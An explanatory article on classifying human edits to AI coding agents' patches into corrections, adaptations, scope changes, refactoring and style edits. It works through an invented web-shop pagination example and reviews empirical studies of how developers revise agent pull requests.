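# Telling error corrections from scope changes and style edits in human changes to AI-written patches

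## What does a human diff on an agent's patch contain?

A coding agent is a program, built around a large language model, that takes a task in ordinary language, reads and edits the files of a software project, runs commands and tests, and submits a change to the code, called a patch. People often alter an agent's patch before it enters the project. Some of these alterations correct the agent's mistakes. Others have different causes: a colleague may have renamed a module while the patch waited, the person who wanted the feature may have thought of something else to ask for, or the reviewer may prefer a different variable name. In each case, the diff shows which lines differ between what the agent wrote and what the project accepted, but not why they were changed.

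### How a project records a change

Many projects keep their code in Git, a version-control system. According to Git's glossary, a commit is a single point in the project's history, and Git stores states rather than changes. Each commit stores a snapshot of the project's files. A change is therefore found by comparing two snapshots, and it depends on which two are compared.

Such a comparison produces a diff. The diff program looks for runs of lines that two files share and prints the groups of lines that differ, which the GNU diff manual calls hunks. A minus sign marks a line that is only in the old file and a plus sign marks a line that is only in the new file, so an altered line appears as a removal and an addition.

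The matching isn't unique, either. In the manual's example, one file holds the lines a, b, c and the other holds c, b, a. If the program matches c, it reports a and b as deleted above it and b and a as added below it. If it matches b, it reports two replacements. Both reports are correct. For everyday edits the program usually produces something close to the shortest description, but which lines the reviewer appears to have changed can still depend on the matching it chose.

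Work in Git happens on branches, which are separate lines of commits. The main branch holds the official state of the project. An agent starts from the state of the main branch at that time, which is the base of its patch, and puts its commits on its own branch. It then opens a pull request, which on the hosting site GitHub is a proposal to merge one branch into another. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a pull request includes a page for discussion, a list of the commits, the results of automated checks, and a diff.

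While the agent's branch is open, other people's work keeps landing on the main branch. A developer can rebase the agent's branch, which means reapplying its changes to a newer base. This often needs no manual work, but if both branches changed the same lines, or if the agent's code calls something that no longer exists, a person has to edit the agent's code.

A diff's contents also depend on which commit the agent's branch is compared with. GitHub's *About comparing branches in pull requests* describes comparisons with either the newest commit on the main branch or the merge base, which is the latest commit that both branches share. A diff against the newest commit changes whenever the main branch gets new commits, even if nobody has touched the agent's branch. Pull requests on GitHub show the diff against the merge base.

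According to GitHub's *Pull request merges*, an ordinary merge keeps every commit from the branch, while "rebase and merge" copies the commits one by one onto the main branch under new identifiers. A squash merge combines them into a single commit on the main branch. That commit contains both the agent's lines and the reviewer's, so anyone who wants to separate them has to go back to the pull request's own list of commits.

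### From submission to merge

The agent patch is the code as the agent first submitted it, and the merged version is the code that finally entered the project. The human diff is what people changed between the two, excluding changes by others.

Human diffs on agents' patches are common. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 157 open-source projects in early 2025. Maintainers merged 475 of them, 261 as a single commit and 214 (45.1% of those merged) after a median of two further commits. The median time to merge was 1.23 hours, so the main branch had little time to change before many of these patches were merged. It can change more when a patch waits for a week.

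The count of 214 only approximates the number of human diffs. It can miss edits, because a developer who amends a commit in place leaves only a single commit behind. It can also include AI revisions, since 298 of the 873 revision commits (34.1%) named Claude as a co-author.

A good deal of editing also happens before a pull request exists, so a study that starts from the submitted patch covers only the later edits. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 logged sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them, with a record of whether the agent or the human wrote each line. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced in these sessions reached a commit. People deleted about 30% of the agents' code outright, and either people overwrote or the agents themselves rewrote the remaining tenth or so. These developers are early adopters who opted in, so the exact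 shares may not hold for others.

A merge also doesn't establish that the code was right. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days each. It first looked for later pull requests that were tagged "fix" and edited at least one of the same files, and found one for 22.9% of the merges. Human annotators and a language model checked against human labels then examined whether the later change repaired the specific problem the agent had introduced, which it did for 4.5% of the merges. So in about four in five of the merges found by the first search, the later fix edited a shared file but didn't repair the agent's change. Agents did much of the work here too, as the same agent had opened 69.6% of the verified fixes.

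### Why developers of agents want these edits

Training a model on human feedback usually means paying annotators to write good answers or to choose between two answers. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) argue in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that edits cost nothing extra, because users make them in the course of their own work, and that they should be of reasonable quality, because users need the result themselves.

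Each record in their setup has three parts, the context *x*, the agent's response *y* and the user's edited version *y′*. A developer can draw three training signals from it:

- The model can learn to produce *y′* when given *x*, as if *y′* were a model answer.
- It can learn to prefer *y′* over *y*, which is a weaker claim, since *y′* may still be far from the best answer.
- The edit distance between *y* and *y′*, roughly the number of small insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other, can serve as a cost that training drives down.

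All three assume that users edit a response because it is deficient, and that more editing means a more deficient response. Misra and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Their experiments used simulated users who edited text to suit a hidden preference, so the assumption was largely built into the setup. It is much less likely to hold for a shared code base.

Companies already train on what users do with a model's output. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, deploys successive versions of its Composer model to users and aggregates their responses into a reward for further training.

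Clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes often rely on information the model didn't have. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied 30,000 patient encounters in which a commercial product drafted the clinical note and a clinician then edited it. It estimates that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one edit with no support in the model's inputs. The clinician might have seen a recent lab result, for example, or had a conversation that nobody recorded. Such an edit can be correct even though the model had no way to write it, and training on it risks teaching the model to make things up. The 45% figure applies only to clinical notes, but edits to code can also rely on information the agent lacked, such as a review comment that arrives after the agent has finished.

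### The causes of an edit

A *correction* is an edit that repairs a failure of the agent's patch to meet the specification. The specification is everything that set out what people wanted when the agent did its work: the issue (a written request or bug report in the project's tracker), the prompt, the project's written rules and its existing code. In one pull request that Watanabe and colleagues examined, the agent's code only gave a warning when a file operation failed. A revision made the program stop instead of continuing in a possibly corrupted state.

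An *adaptation* is an edit needed because something elsewhere in the project changed after the agent wrote its patch. Watanabe and colleagues sort revisions by kind of work, such as fix, feature, documentation or build, and have no category for adaptations. An edit that adapts a patch to a renamed module would probably count as a "fix" or "chore". These categories are reasonable for their purpose, but the number of fixes can't be used as a count of the agent's errors.

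A *scope change* meets a requirement that somebody added or altered after the agent wrote its patch. One revision in the same collection extended a pull request review tool to handle multi-line comments. This was a scope change if the maintainers first thought of it during review, but the same code would be correcting the agent's omission if the original request already covered it.

*Refactoring* restructures code without changing what it does. Another reviewer found the same start-up logic in several places and moved it into one shared module. (Watanabe and colleagues note that this also improved the error handling, so even their example of refactoring was not entirely pure.)

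The remaining changes are *style edits*, which alter naming, layout or idiom without changing behaviour and which no written project rule requires. Removing an unused import, for example, is a correction if the project's written rules forbid unused imports and a style edit otherwise.

Real diffs mix these causes. Software researchers call a commit or diff that serves several purposes "tangled", and call splitting it up "untangling". Tangling was common long before coding agents. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, labelled the changed lines of 3,498 bug-fixing commits in Java projects and estimated that only 17% to 32% of the changes repaired the bug. Much of the rest was tests and documentation. For production code alone, they estimated that 66% to 87% of the changes repaired the bug.

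### An invented example

The following case is made up, and small enough to check by eye. In an issue, a maintainer of a web shop asks for a function `list_orders(page, size)` that returns one page of orders, where the first page has the number 1. The agent submits this:

```python
def list_orders(page, size):
    start = page * size
    rows = db.fetch_orders(start, size)
    return [to_json(row) for row in rows]


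# the next function was in the file before the agent came
def order_title(order):
    return 'Order ' + str(order.id)
```

`fetch_orders` counts order positions from 0, so for page 1 with a page size of 20, the agent's code starts at position 20. A shopkeeper who asks for the first page doesn't see the first twenty orders.

While the pull request is open, another developer renames the module `db` to `store` on the main branch. The maintainer then comments on the pull request that nobody should be able to request more than 100 orders at a time. A reviewer rebases the branch, edits the code and merges it. The letters on the right mark the edits and are not part of the code.

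```python
def list_orders(page, size):
    size = min(size, 100)                       # C
    start = (page - 1) * size                   # A
    orders = store.fetch_orders(start, size)    # B, D
    return [to_json(row) for row in orders]     # D


# the next function was in the file before the agent came
def order_title(order):
    return "Order " + str(order.id)             # E
```

(The file gets its modules through one general import line that names none of them, so the rename leaves that line alone.)

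| Edit | What changes | Cause | Where the reason stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `page` becomes `(page - 1)` | correction | in the issue |
| B | `db` becomes `store` | adaptation | in the history of the main branch |
| C | a new line caps `size` at 100 | scope change | in a comment later than the agent patch |
| D | `rows` becomes `orders`, on two lines | style edit | nowhere |
| E | other quotation marks in a neighbouring function | style edit (formatting) | nowhere |
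| U | `db` becomes `store` on 12 lines in other files | another developer's work, outside the human diff | in the history of the main branch |

Five lines in the merged version are new or altered, and one of them contains the correction. A careless comparison of the whole project as the agent left it with the whole project after the merge also includes U, which raises the total to 17 lines, still with only one correction. The size of an edit doesn't show its importance either. Edit A adds six characters and the cap on `size` adds more than twenty, so edit distance penalizes the agent several times as much for a requirement that did not yet exist as for its actual mistake. Edit E is on a line that the agent didn't write.

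The diff program does little to separate these edits. It puts A, B, C and D into one hunk because they are on adjacent lines, and E into a second. In the first hunk it shows three deleted lines and four added lines, but not which new line replaced which old one. Assigning one label per hunk would therefore give the correction the same label as three edits that have other causes.

Labeling each line, as Herbold and colleagues did, works better and isolates A. It still fails on the line that fetches the orders, which contains both B and D. The new module name (B) is an adaptation and the new variable name (D) is a matter of taste, so any single label is wrong about half the line. Jeong and colleagues had the same problem with clinical notes and chose a different unit, the atomic edit, which they define as the smallest change in the text attributable to "a single underlying clinician intent".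 By that definition, D is one edit spread over two lines, and B is another edit that shares one of those lines. Drawing the boundary of an edit requires knowing the intent behind it. The clinicians hadn't written theirs down, so Jeong and colleagues had a language model infer it from the two versions of the note.

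## When is an edit a correction, and when a new requirement or a preference?

Whether an edit is a correction depends on whether the agent's patch fell short of what people had asked for by the time the agent worked. We can judge this without knowing what the reviewer was thinking. Reviewers seldom write down why they changed a line, but much of what people had asked for is on record.

### A test in three steps

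The test takes one edit at a time:

1. Did the agent patch fail something that its specification demanded? Whoever applies the test has to name the demand and describe a case in which the patch, running on its own base, doesn't meet it.
2. Was that demand in force when the agent worked, and could the agent have found it?
3. Would a competent maintainer who doesn't share the editor's taste still require the change?

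If all three answers are yes, the edit is a correction.

A separate question about the date is useful because it makes people check, even though the specification by definition includes only what was available to tell the agent what people wanted. They apply the test after the merge, with the review discussion in front of them, and a limit that everybody accepted during review can easily seem to have been obvious from the start. The question about taste is there because issues contain words like "clean" and "robust", from which a determined reader can derive almost any edit.

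Edit A in the invented web shop is clearly a correction. The maintainer wrote in the issue that the first page is number 1, but the agent's function returns the second page for that number. This requirement existed before the agent started, and no maintainer would accept a first page that leaves out the first twenty orders, whatever their style preferences.

Edit B, which replaces `db` with `store`, is an adaptation rather than a correction. The agent's line worked on its own base, where the module still had its old name, and breaks only after the rebase. Every maintainer would still insist on the edit, so a yes to the question about taste is little evidence by itself that an edit is a correction. Running the agent's patch on the newest main branch instead of its own base would give the wrong answer here, because the function would crash on every call and using the old name would look like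 the agent's worst mistake.

Edit C caps `size` at 100. Without the cap, a request for 5,000 orders returns up to 5,000 orders, which meets the requirements in the issue. The maintainer introduced the limit only in a later comment, so C is a scope change, even if the limit is sensible.

Nobody had asked for edit D, and a maintainer who likes the name `rows` would have merged the function without it. Edit E changes the quotation marks on a line that was in the file before the agent's patch. Even if the project had a written rule in favour of double quotation marks, an earlier developer would have broken it, not the agent.

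### Where existing schemes draw the line

Researchers have classified software changes since the 1970s, but none of their schemes quite separates edit A from the other four.

The oldest scheme still in common use, from Swanson's *The Dimensions of Maintenance* (1976), divides maintenance into corrective, adaptive and perfective work. Later writers disagree about what these terms cover. Bernstein's teaching slides, *The Maintenance of Software Products*, give the definitions from the international standard ISO/IEC 14764, in which adaptive maintenance keeps a product usable when its environment changes and perfective maintenance satisfies additional requirements, including new features. *A First Look at Conventional Commits Classification*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), equates new features with adaptive changes. The cap on `size` is therefore perfective under the standard but adaptive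 under Zeng and colleagues' definition. Only the standard's use of "adaptive" resembles what an adaptation means here.

The standard also sorts repairs by where people find the fault. Corrective maintenance repairs defects found in production, while preventive maintenance repairs faults found during development, before they cause failures. Under a literal reading, edit A is preventive because the reviewer caught the mistake before any shopkeeper used the function. The distinction helps teams that maintain released software, but it is irrelevant to whether the agent did what people asked.

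In *Types of software evolution and software maintenance*, Khan, Chapin and colleagues proposed classifying changes by evidence an observer can check rather than by people's intentions. The scheme is based on whether there was a change in the software, its documentation, its properties, or the functionality customers experience. This is attractive for human diffs, where the intentions are mostly missing. But edits A and C both change the software and what the shopkeeper gets from it, so these comparisons can't tell them apart. They differ in when somebody first asked for the behaviour, which can't be found by comparing the code before and after.

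#### Commit types

Some projects ask developers to label their own commits. Under the Conventional Commits Specification, a commit message starts with a type, as in "fix: prevent racing of requests". Zeng and colleagues found that 116 of 3,058 popular GitHub projects had adopted the convention by 2023. According to *ComBeautify* (2026), the specification formally defines only two of the types, *feat* for new features and *fix* for bug fixes.

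Zeng and colleagues found 52 posts about problems with types among the issues in the specification's repository and the questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. In 30 of them, the developer didn't know which type to use. They therefore wrote definitions for ten types. Five describe the purpose of a change: *fix*, *feat*, *refactor*, *perf* (better performance) and *style* (readability, including variable names and indentation). Four describe the thing changed: *docs*, *test*, *ci* (the configuration of automated checks) and *build*. The last type, *chore*, covers everything else. If a change fits both a purpose type and a type for the thing changed, it gets the purpose type, so restructuring a test file counts as *refactor*.

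Edit A is then a *fix*, edit C a *feat*, and edits D and E are *style*, which is close to what the three-step test gives. Edit B is harder to classify because Zeng and colleagues list resolving merge conflicts under *chore*, but a developer who has just seen the program crash after a rebase may well write "fix". The boundary between *fix* and *feat* is also less clear than it looks. A reviewer could describe the cap as "fix: limit page size", and a reader with only the message and the diff would have no reason to object.

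A commit also gets only one type, so if it has two purposes, one goes unrecorded, as *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* (2026) points out. Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem in their labelled data by excluding commits that had several types. Two annotators then disagreed on only 79 of 2,000 commits. When Watanabe and colleagues applied the same types to whole pull requests and allowed several labels for each, their annotators initially agreed on 75.8% of the labels. The tasks differ in other ways too, but a human diff is usually more like these pull requests than the single-type commits.

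The instructions for classifying commits in *PROBE* (2026) explicitly count a mixed commit as a bug fix if any part of it repairs behaviour that was really broken, even if the repair is a small hunk in a large refactoring. This rule works well for finding commits that contain a fix, but it can't be used to label lines, since all five edits in the web shop would become bug fixes just because edit A is one.

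#### Functional and evolvability defects

Research on code review uses a different division, between functional and evolvability defects. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, call a defect functional if it may cause the system to fail when the code runs. An evolvability defect makes the code less compliant with standards, more error-prone, or harder to understand, modify or extend. They classified 388 findings from nine reviews at a software company and 371 from 23 student reviews. Excluding false alarms, 77% of the defects in the company reviews and 85% of those in the student reviews were evolvability defects.

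Those figures count what reviewers pointed out. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) classified what changed between the code submitted for review and the code accepted, which is much closer to a human diff. It covered more than 1,400 changes in two projects, ConQAT (a toolkit for monitoring software quality) and GROMACS (a molecular simulator). Evolvability changes made up about 81% and 75% of two ConQAT samples and 69% in GROMACS. Both studies chose the functional label in doubtful cases, so the functional share is, if anything, too high. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) found a similar pattern in review comments on agents' pull requests, using a related set of categories.

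Functional changes can include new requirements, and evolvability changes can include corrections, so this ratio of roughly three to one doesn't mean that a quarter of reviewers' changes are corrections. Edits B and C both change how the program runs, so they would count as functional alongside edit A. One kind of functional defect in the categories Cynthia and colleagues used is functionality that is "missing or implemented incorrectly", which covers both something the agent omitted and something nobody had yet asked for. Evolvability defects include breaches of written standards, and repairing one of those is a correction.

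Applied to the web shop, the schemes give the following labels.

| Edit | Three-step test | ISO maintenance type | Commit type | Review defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, page offset | correction | preventive | *fix* | functional |
| B, renamed module | adaptation | adaptive, if another module counts as environment | *chore* or *fix* | functional |
| C, cap on `size` | scope change | perfective | *feat* | functional |
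| D, variable name | style edit | no clear match | *style* | evolvability, if the reviewers agree that `rows` is a poor name |
| E, quotation marks | style edit | no clear match | *style* | evolvability at most |

### Hard cases

The web shop example is easy because the issue states the one thing the agent got wrong. Real specifications leave more out.

#### A requirement that every insider knows

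Suppose the shop's staff place test orders to try out the checkout, and they all know that these orders never belong in a list. The issue doesn't mention test orders, the agent's function returns them, and the reviewer adds a filter. Whether the filter is a correction depends on what was in the project at the time. If the other functions that list orders all filter out test orders, the agent could have learned the rule from the existing code, and the filter is a correction. If the staff knew the rule but nobody had written it down, the agent had no information about it.

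In that second situation, the requirement already applied, but the agent couldn't have found it. "Scope change" is the least bad label, because the requirement entered the specification only when somebody wrote it down. The label may seem a little odd to the staff, who hadn't changed their minds about anything, but "correction" would be worse because it would imply that the agent was at fault for a gap in the issue.

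A request still includes requirements that are too obvious to state, such as that the function shouldn't crash when the last page is shorter than the others. But a reviewer can also add protection against a case that already worked. *PROBE* doesn't count a commit that handles an edge case as a bug fix if that case wasn't broken before. The same rule makes sense for human diffs, and it requires anyone who calls the edit a correction to produce an input on which the code failed before the edit.

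#### Written conventions and a reviewer's own

Cynthia and colleagues describe a pull request in which the agent made a user interface remember the user's chosen view. The feature worked, but the patch failed the project's check by Prettier, a program that enforces a fixed code layout, so a developer corrected the formatting before merging. The edit did not change the program's behavior, but it was a correction because the project had a formatting rule and an automated check for it. Zeng and colleagues would classify it as *style*, since their definition includes addressing warnings from code-checking tools. A count of *style* commits therefore mixes corrections like this one with edits made only out of preference.

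Edits to names are hard to classify when nearly all the existing code follows a naming pattern but no document requires it, because such a pattern falls between a written rule and a reviewer's own habit. The definitions used here treat a change to match the pattern as a style edit, since the pattern shows what people have done but not whether they would reject a patch that did otherwise. Patterns in behaviour are different, because if every other function filters out test orders, a new one that doesn't will give shopkeepers inconsistent lists. Some maintainers will find the treatment of naming too lenient towards the agent, and they can settle the matter by writing the rule down.

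Some conventions can't become rules that a program checks. Mehrpour and LaToza found that automated tools might catch more of the defects that reviewers find if they better supported project-specific rules. Other defects, in their view, might need tools that simulate human judgement. For those, somebody still has to ask whether another competent maintainer would insist on the change.

How much personal taste matters probably varies between teams. In 973 tasks from ConQAT, Beller and colleagues found that who reviewed the code had no statistically significant effect on the number of changes. The developers attributed this to having worked together for a long time, some for more than eight years. But two reviewers can make the same number of changes and still want different things, and a team that receives patches from an agent may not have worked together for so long.

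#### Missing tests

If the project's written rules require a test with every new function and the agent didn't write one, adding it is a correction. Without such a rule, a reviewer who asks for tests is adding a requirement.

Often, though, the reviewer adds a test because of another edit. For example, a test that page 1 starts with the first order may accompany a correction to the page offset. Such a test should be labeled with the same cause as the edit that prompted it, because Zeng and colleagues give purpose precedence over object. Sharing that cause doesn't make the test evidence of a bug, and *PROBE* rejects commits that change only tests.

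#### Slow but correct code

The agent could have written `list_orders` to load every order in the database and then pick out twenty. This would return the right answer immediately on a small shop's data, but it might take a minute with several million orders.

If the issue sets a time limit, or the base contains a setting that aborts any request after ten seconds, there is a requirement that the patch fails in some case, so rewriting the query is a correction. If there is neither, and the shop is small, the reviewer has improved code that already worked. Zeng and colleagues would classify this change as *perf*, separate from *refactor*. Among the causes used here, it is closest to refactoring because the function returns the same orders as before. The size of the real database also matters, and the agent may have had no access to it.

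#### Security hardening

Security edits are easy to misjudge because they all sound obligatory. Zeng and colleagues found developers who wanted a separate "security" type for fixes to security bugs, but such a label would hide the difference between corrections and precautions, which matters for attribution. If the agent's function lets one shopkeeper read another's orders, while the rest of the code checks who is making the request, the repair is a correction. Adding a second check behind one that already works is a precaution, and competent maintainers can disagree about whether it's worth having.

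Edit C also has a security purpose. Without a limit, someone could exhaust the server's memory by requesting ten million orders at once, and a strict reviewer might argue that every public function obviously needs some limit. That argument has some merit, and it would be stronger if the shop's other functions had limits. But nothing in the issue or the code the agent could read would have led it to choose 100 rather than 50 or 500. One could call the existence of a limit a correction and its value a scope change, but both are on the same short line of the diff.

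#### An issue with two defensible readings

The issue about `list_orders` doesn't specify what should happen when someone requests page 50 of a three-page list. The agent's code returns an empty list. A reviewer might prefer an error message and change the function to return one. Both behaviors are reasonable readings of the issue, so the reviewer's edit settles a question the issue left open. That makes it a scope change, even if the reviewer thinks an error message was intended all along.

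A practical check is to show the issue and the base code to a few maintainers who haven't seen the edit, and ask what the function should do. If they disagree, the agent didn't miss a requirement. Tests can't replace this check, because a test can also require more than the issue does. Perhaps the agent should have asked before choosing, but the reviewer's line of code doesn't correct a failure to ask.

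Whether Edit A is a correction depends on the maintainer's statement that the first page is number 1. Without that statement, the agent could have defended counting pages from 0, as programmers often do, unless the rest of the shop's code counted from 1.

### Dating a requirement

In most of these cases, the classification depends on what the agent could have read while it worked on its first submission. A review comment therefore counts as later than the patch, even if the agent revised its code in response.

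Dates are easiest to establish for written rules and existing code, because anyone can check out the base commit and read the contributor guide as it was then. A rule added to the main branch the next day wasn't part of the specification.

Issues need more care, because people edit them. GitHub displays the date an issue was opened, which doesn't change when the text is edited, but it also keeps earlier versions of the text. Suppose the maintainer opened the web shop issue on Monday at 9:00, the agent worked from 10:00 to 10:15, and on Wednesday the maintainer added "at most 100 orders per page" to the description. A reader who sees only the current text would conclude that the agent had ignored a clear instruction, but the edit history shows that the maintainer added it two days after the agent finished.

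The prompt can contain demands that appear nowhere else, such as "keep it under fifty lines" or "don't touch the database module". It can also narrow the task, so that something in the issue no longer applies. Public pull requests often don't include the prompt. Without it, a labeller who finds a requirement in the issue can still establish that the agent was told about it, but one who doesn't find it there can't establish that the agent wasn't told.

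A comment's timestamp is easy to misuse because a requirement may be much older than the comment that states it. When a reviewer writes on Wednesday that page 1 leaves out the first orders, the comment is later than the agent patch, but the requirement was already in the issue on Monday. Before calling an edit a scope change, one has to search the earlier records for the same requirement.

When an issue links to another ticket, it matters whether the agent could open that ticket. The web shop issue might link to a ticket in the company's internal tracker, where a colleague had written the week before that no request may return more than 100 orders. If the agent could open the link, edit C is a correction. If the tracker required a password that the agent didn't have, the limit already applied, but the agent had no way to read it.

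Beller and colleagues found that 10% to 22% of the changes made during review had no review comment behind them. In ConQAT, the developers explained that the code's author had nearly always made these changes unprompted. In GROMACS, where the team was more spread out, the researchers couldn't rule out that some requests had come by mailing list or chat. So a missing comment doesn't show that an edit was a matter of taste, or that nobody had asked for it. For example, a reviewer might fix the page offset without commenting, and the reason would still be in the issue.

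Commit dates are weaker evidence than comment timestamps, which come from the hosting site and are harder to get wrong. Git records an author date for when someone first wrote the change and a committer date for when someone last created the commit. A rebase updates the committer date, and both dates normally come from the clock on the developer's computer.

### If review is where people discover the specification

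The strongest objection to all this is that better records wouldn't help, because there was often nothing definite to record before the review. People find out what they want by looking at code. The maintainer of the web shop may never have thought about page sizes until seeing the finished function, and may then say, sincerely, that of course there had to be a limit. On this view, there was no fact on Monday about whether the demand was "in force", and the reviewer's edits complete the specification.

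Research practice gives the objection some support. Mäntylä and Lassenius count something as a defect if the review team finds it and agrees that it is a deviation from quality. Their definition does not depend on what the code's author had been told, so the missing cap is as much a defect as the wrong page offset. They also cite a handbook with an even broader rule: "A defect is counted every time you make a program change." Under that rule, every human edit is a correction, even one that adds a requirement or reflects a preference.

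The objection is right that no sharp line separates corrections from other edits when the edit draws on insider knowledge or the issue is ambiguous. A labeller who forces every edit into one class or the other will make up some of the answers, so labellers need an "undetermined" option. The share of corrections in a set of human diffs also depends on how generously the labeller reads the specification, so a percentage means little without the rules for that reading.

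But the part about dates still holds, because it doesn't depend on what anybody wanted. One can ask whether a competent programmer could have written the merged line from only the issue, the prompt and the base. Such a programmer could have written the line for the page offset, but not the one setting a cap of exactly 100, even if the maintainer had wanted that cap for years. Mäntylä and Lassenius's definition works well for studying what reviews find, but whether the agent made a mistake depends on the information it had.

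Reviewers also ask for things that turn out not to be part of the specification. In GROMACS, 35% of review suggestions led to no change because the author and the reviewer agreed to drop them. In the two ConQAT samples, the figures were 7% and 9%. A demand that first appears in review may be a discovery about what the project needs, or it may be an idea that is dropped during the discussion.

Maintainers can also add what they discover to the specification for the next patch. If the maintainer of the web shop adds the limit of 100 to the contributor guide, and an agent later submits a function `list_customers` without a cap, the reviewer will add the same line as before, but this time the edit will be a correction.

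## What do people change in agents' pull requests?

The base rate of corrections is the share of unexplained edits in human diffs that are corrections. It is the probability that such an edit is a correction, before anyone looks further. The closest studies sort edits by kind of work, usually with the commit types of Zeng and colleagues, and count pull requests or commits rather than lines, so they don't measure this base rate.

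### Revisions to Claude Code's pull requests

Watanabe and colleagues inspected every commit after the first in the 214 revised pull requests and labeled each pull request with every type of change that applied.

| Type of revision | Pull requests | Share of the 214 |
|---|---|---|
| *fix* | 102 | 47.7% |
| *docs* | 62 | 29.0% |
| *refactor* | 58 | 27.1% |
| *style* | 50 | 23.4% |
| *chore* | 45 | 21.0% |
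| *test* | 35 | 16.4% |
| *feat* | 33 | 15.4% |
| *build* | 30 | 14.0% |
| *ci* | 15 | 7.0% |
| *perf* | 3 | 1.4% |

The shares add up to about 202% because the average pull request has about two labels. Each type counts only once per pull request, so three bug fixes and two style changes become one *fix* and one *style*. The 47.7% is therefore the share of pull requests with at least one fix, not the share of changed lines or edits that repair bugs. The invented web shop's pull request would count under *fix*, *feat* and *style*. If every pull request were like it, 100% would contain a fix, but only one in five new or altered lines would contain a correction.

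The labels are also less certain than the decimals suggest. The two labellers initially agreed on 541 of 844 labels (64.1%), a figure that isn't adjusted for chance agreement. One of them then proposed a final label for each disputed case, and the authors discussed it until they all agreed. Another pair of labellers could easily have produced a different figure for style, for example.

Knowing a revision's type also isn't enough to determine its cause. One *build* revision updated a linter (a program that checks code for likely mistakes and irregular style) because the old version didn't work with a newer version of the Go programming language. If the project had already moved to the newer Go when the agent started, the agent missed something, but if the project moved later, the edit is an adaptation.

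People didn't make all of these revisions. Claude co-authored at least one revision commit in 88 of the 214 pull requests. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied a different collection, agents' pull requests that repaired earlier merges, and found that agents wrote on average 87.4% of the commits between the first push and the merge. Watanabe and colleagues also don't describe removing commits that only bring in new work from the main branch.

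For each agent pull request, the study includes one that the same developer made in the same project without Claude Code. Of the merged pull requests, 58.5% of the human ones and 54.9% of the agent's went in as a single commit, a difference that could be due to chance. Later commits changed a median of 94.3% as many lines as the first submission in the agent's pull requests, and 121.1% in the human ones. Revising a pull request is evidently ordinary practice, so a revision to an agent's patch is by itself weak evidence about the agent. Watanabe and colleagues sorted the revisions by type only for the agent's pull requests, so whether agents' patches need more bug fixes than people's remains open.

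### A different picture from commit messages

Refactoring is more prominent in Cynthia and colleagues' study of 6,819 accepted pull requests from four agents (Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex). They counted a pull request as modified if a developer added a commit after the agent's first submission. They separated core developers, who had written or reviewed the largest shares of their project's pull requests, from peripheral ones. Peripheral developers modified 1,353 of 5,759 pull requests (23.5%), and core developers modified 300 of 1,060 (28.3%).

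Two of the authors sorted 360 of the developers' commit messages by type of change. Bug fixes and refactoring together made up 36.2% of peripheral developers' commits, while refactoring and documentation together made up 38.5% of core developers' commits.

The paper gives two conflicting counts of pull requests that developers modified. The counts for its two groups add up to 1,653, or 24.2% of accepted pull requests, but its description of the method gives 4,339, which would be 63.6%. The larger number may count commits, since 2.6 commits per modified pull request would be plausible, but the paper calls them pull requests. The smaller count fits the percentages in the rest of the paper, so it is the better one to use, with some caution.

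Part of the disagreement with Watanabe and colleagues comes from the denominators. They report shares of pull requests, which may have several labels each, while Cynthia and colleagues report shares of commits. If we divide the 102 fixes in the table above by all 433 labels instead of by 214 pull requests, the share of fixes falls to 23.6%. Fixes and refactoring together make up 37.0% of labels, close to the 36.2% for peripheral developers. Some of that closeness must be luck, because each label describes a whole pull request rather than a commit. A gap remains for core developers, since refactoring and documentation make up 38.5% of their commits but 27.7% of the labels in the table.

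Several features of the designs could explain what is left:

- Cynthia and colleagues labelled the message, while Watanabe and colleagues inspected the commits. If the web shop's reviewer had put all the edits into one commit called "Fix page offset", the cap on `size` and the new variable name would have disappeared behind the word "fix".
- Cynthia and colleagues discarded ambiguous messages and drew new ones. If developers describe a planned refactoring carefully but write "address comments" for small repairs, this raises the share of refactoring. The bias could also run the other way.
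- A sample of commits gives more weight to people who commit often. One core developer made 19 commits to a single pull request, fixing type errors, tidying the style, adjusting imports and undoing one of Copilot's commits. The same work in one commit would have had one chance of entering the sample instead of nineteen.
- Cynthia and colleagues tried to exclude the agents' own later commits, and Watanabe and colleagues kept them.
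- Watanabe and colleagues looked at one agent in its first two months, in projects with at least 10 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users). Cynthia and colleagues looked at four agents over a longer period, in projects with at least 100.

The same commits can give different results depending on how a study infers their purpose. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) studied changes made to code after it was merged. When they sorted commits by keywords, code from the agent Devin appeared to change for different reasons than human code. Neither the language models they tried nor their human labels confirmed that difference.

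### How often do people edit at all?

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, report a much lower rate of human edits. They inspected 364 merged agent pull requests by hand and found commits by a reviewer in 28 of them (7.7%). In another 28, the agent revised its own code after feedback, and in 288 they saw neither.

| Study | Agents | What counts as an edit | Share of merged pull requests |
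|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | Claude Code | any commit after the first | 45.1% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Claude Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex | a developer's commit after the agent's submission | 24.2% |
| Peralta and colleagues | the same four and Devin | a reviewer's commit before the merge | 7.7% |

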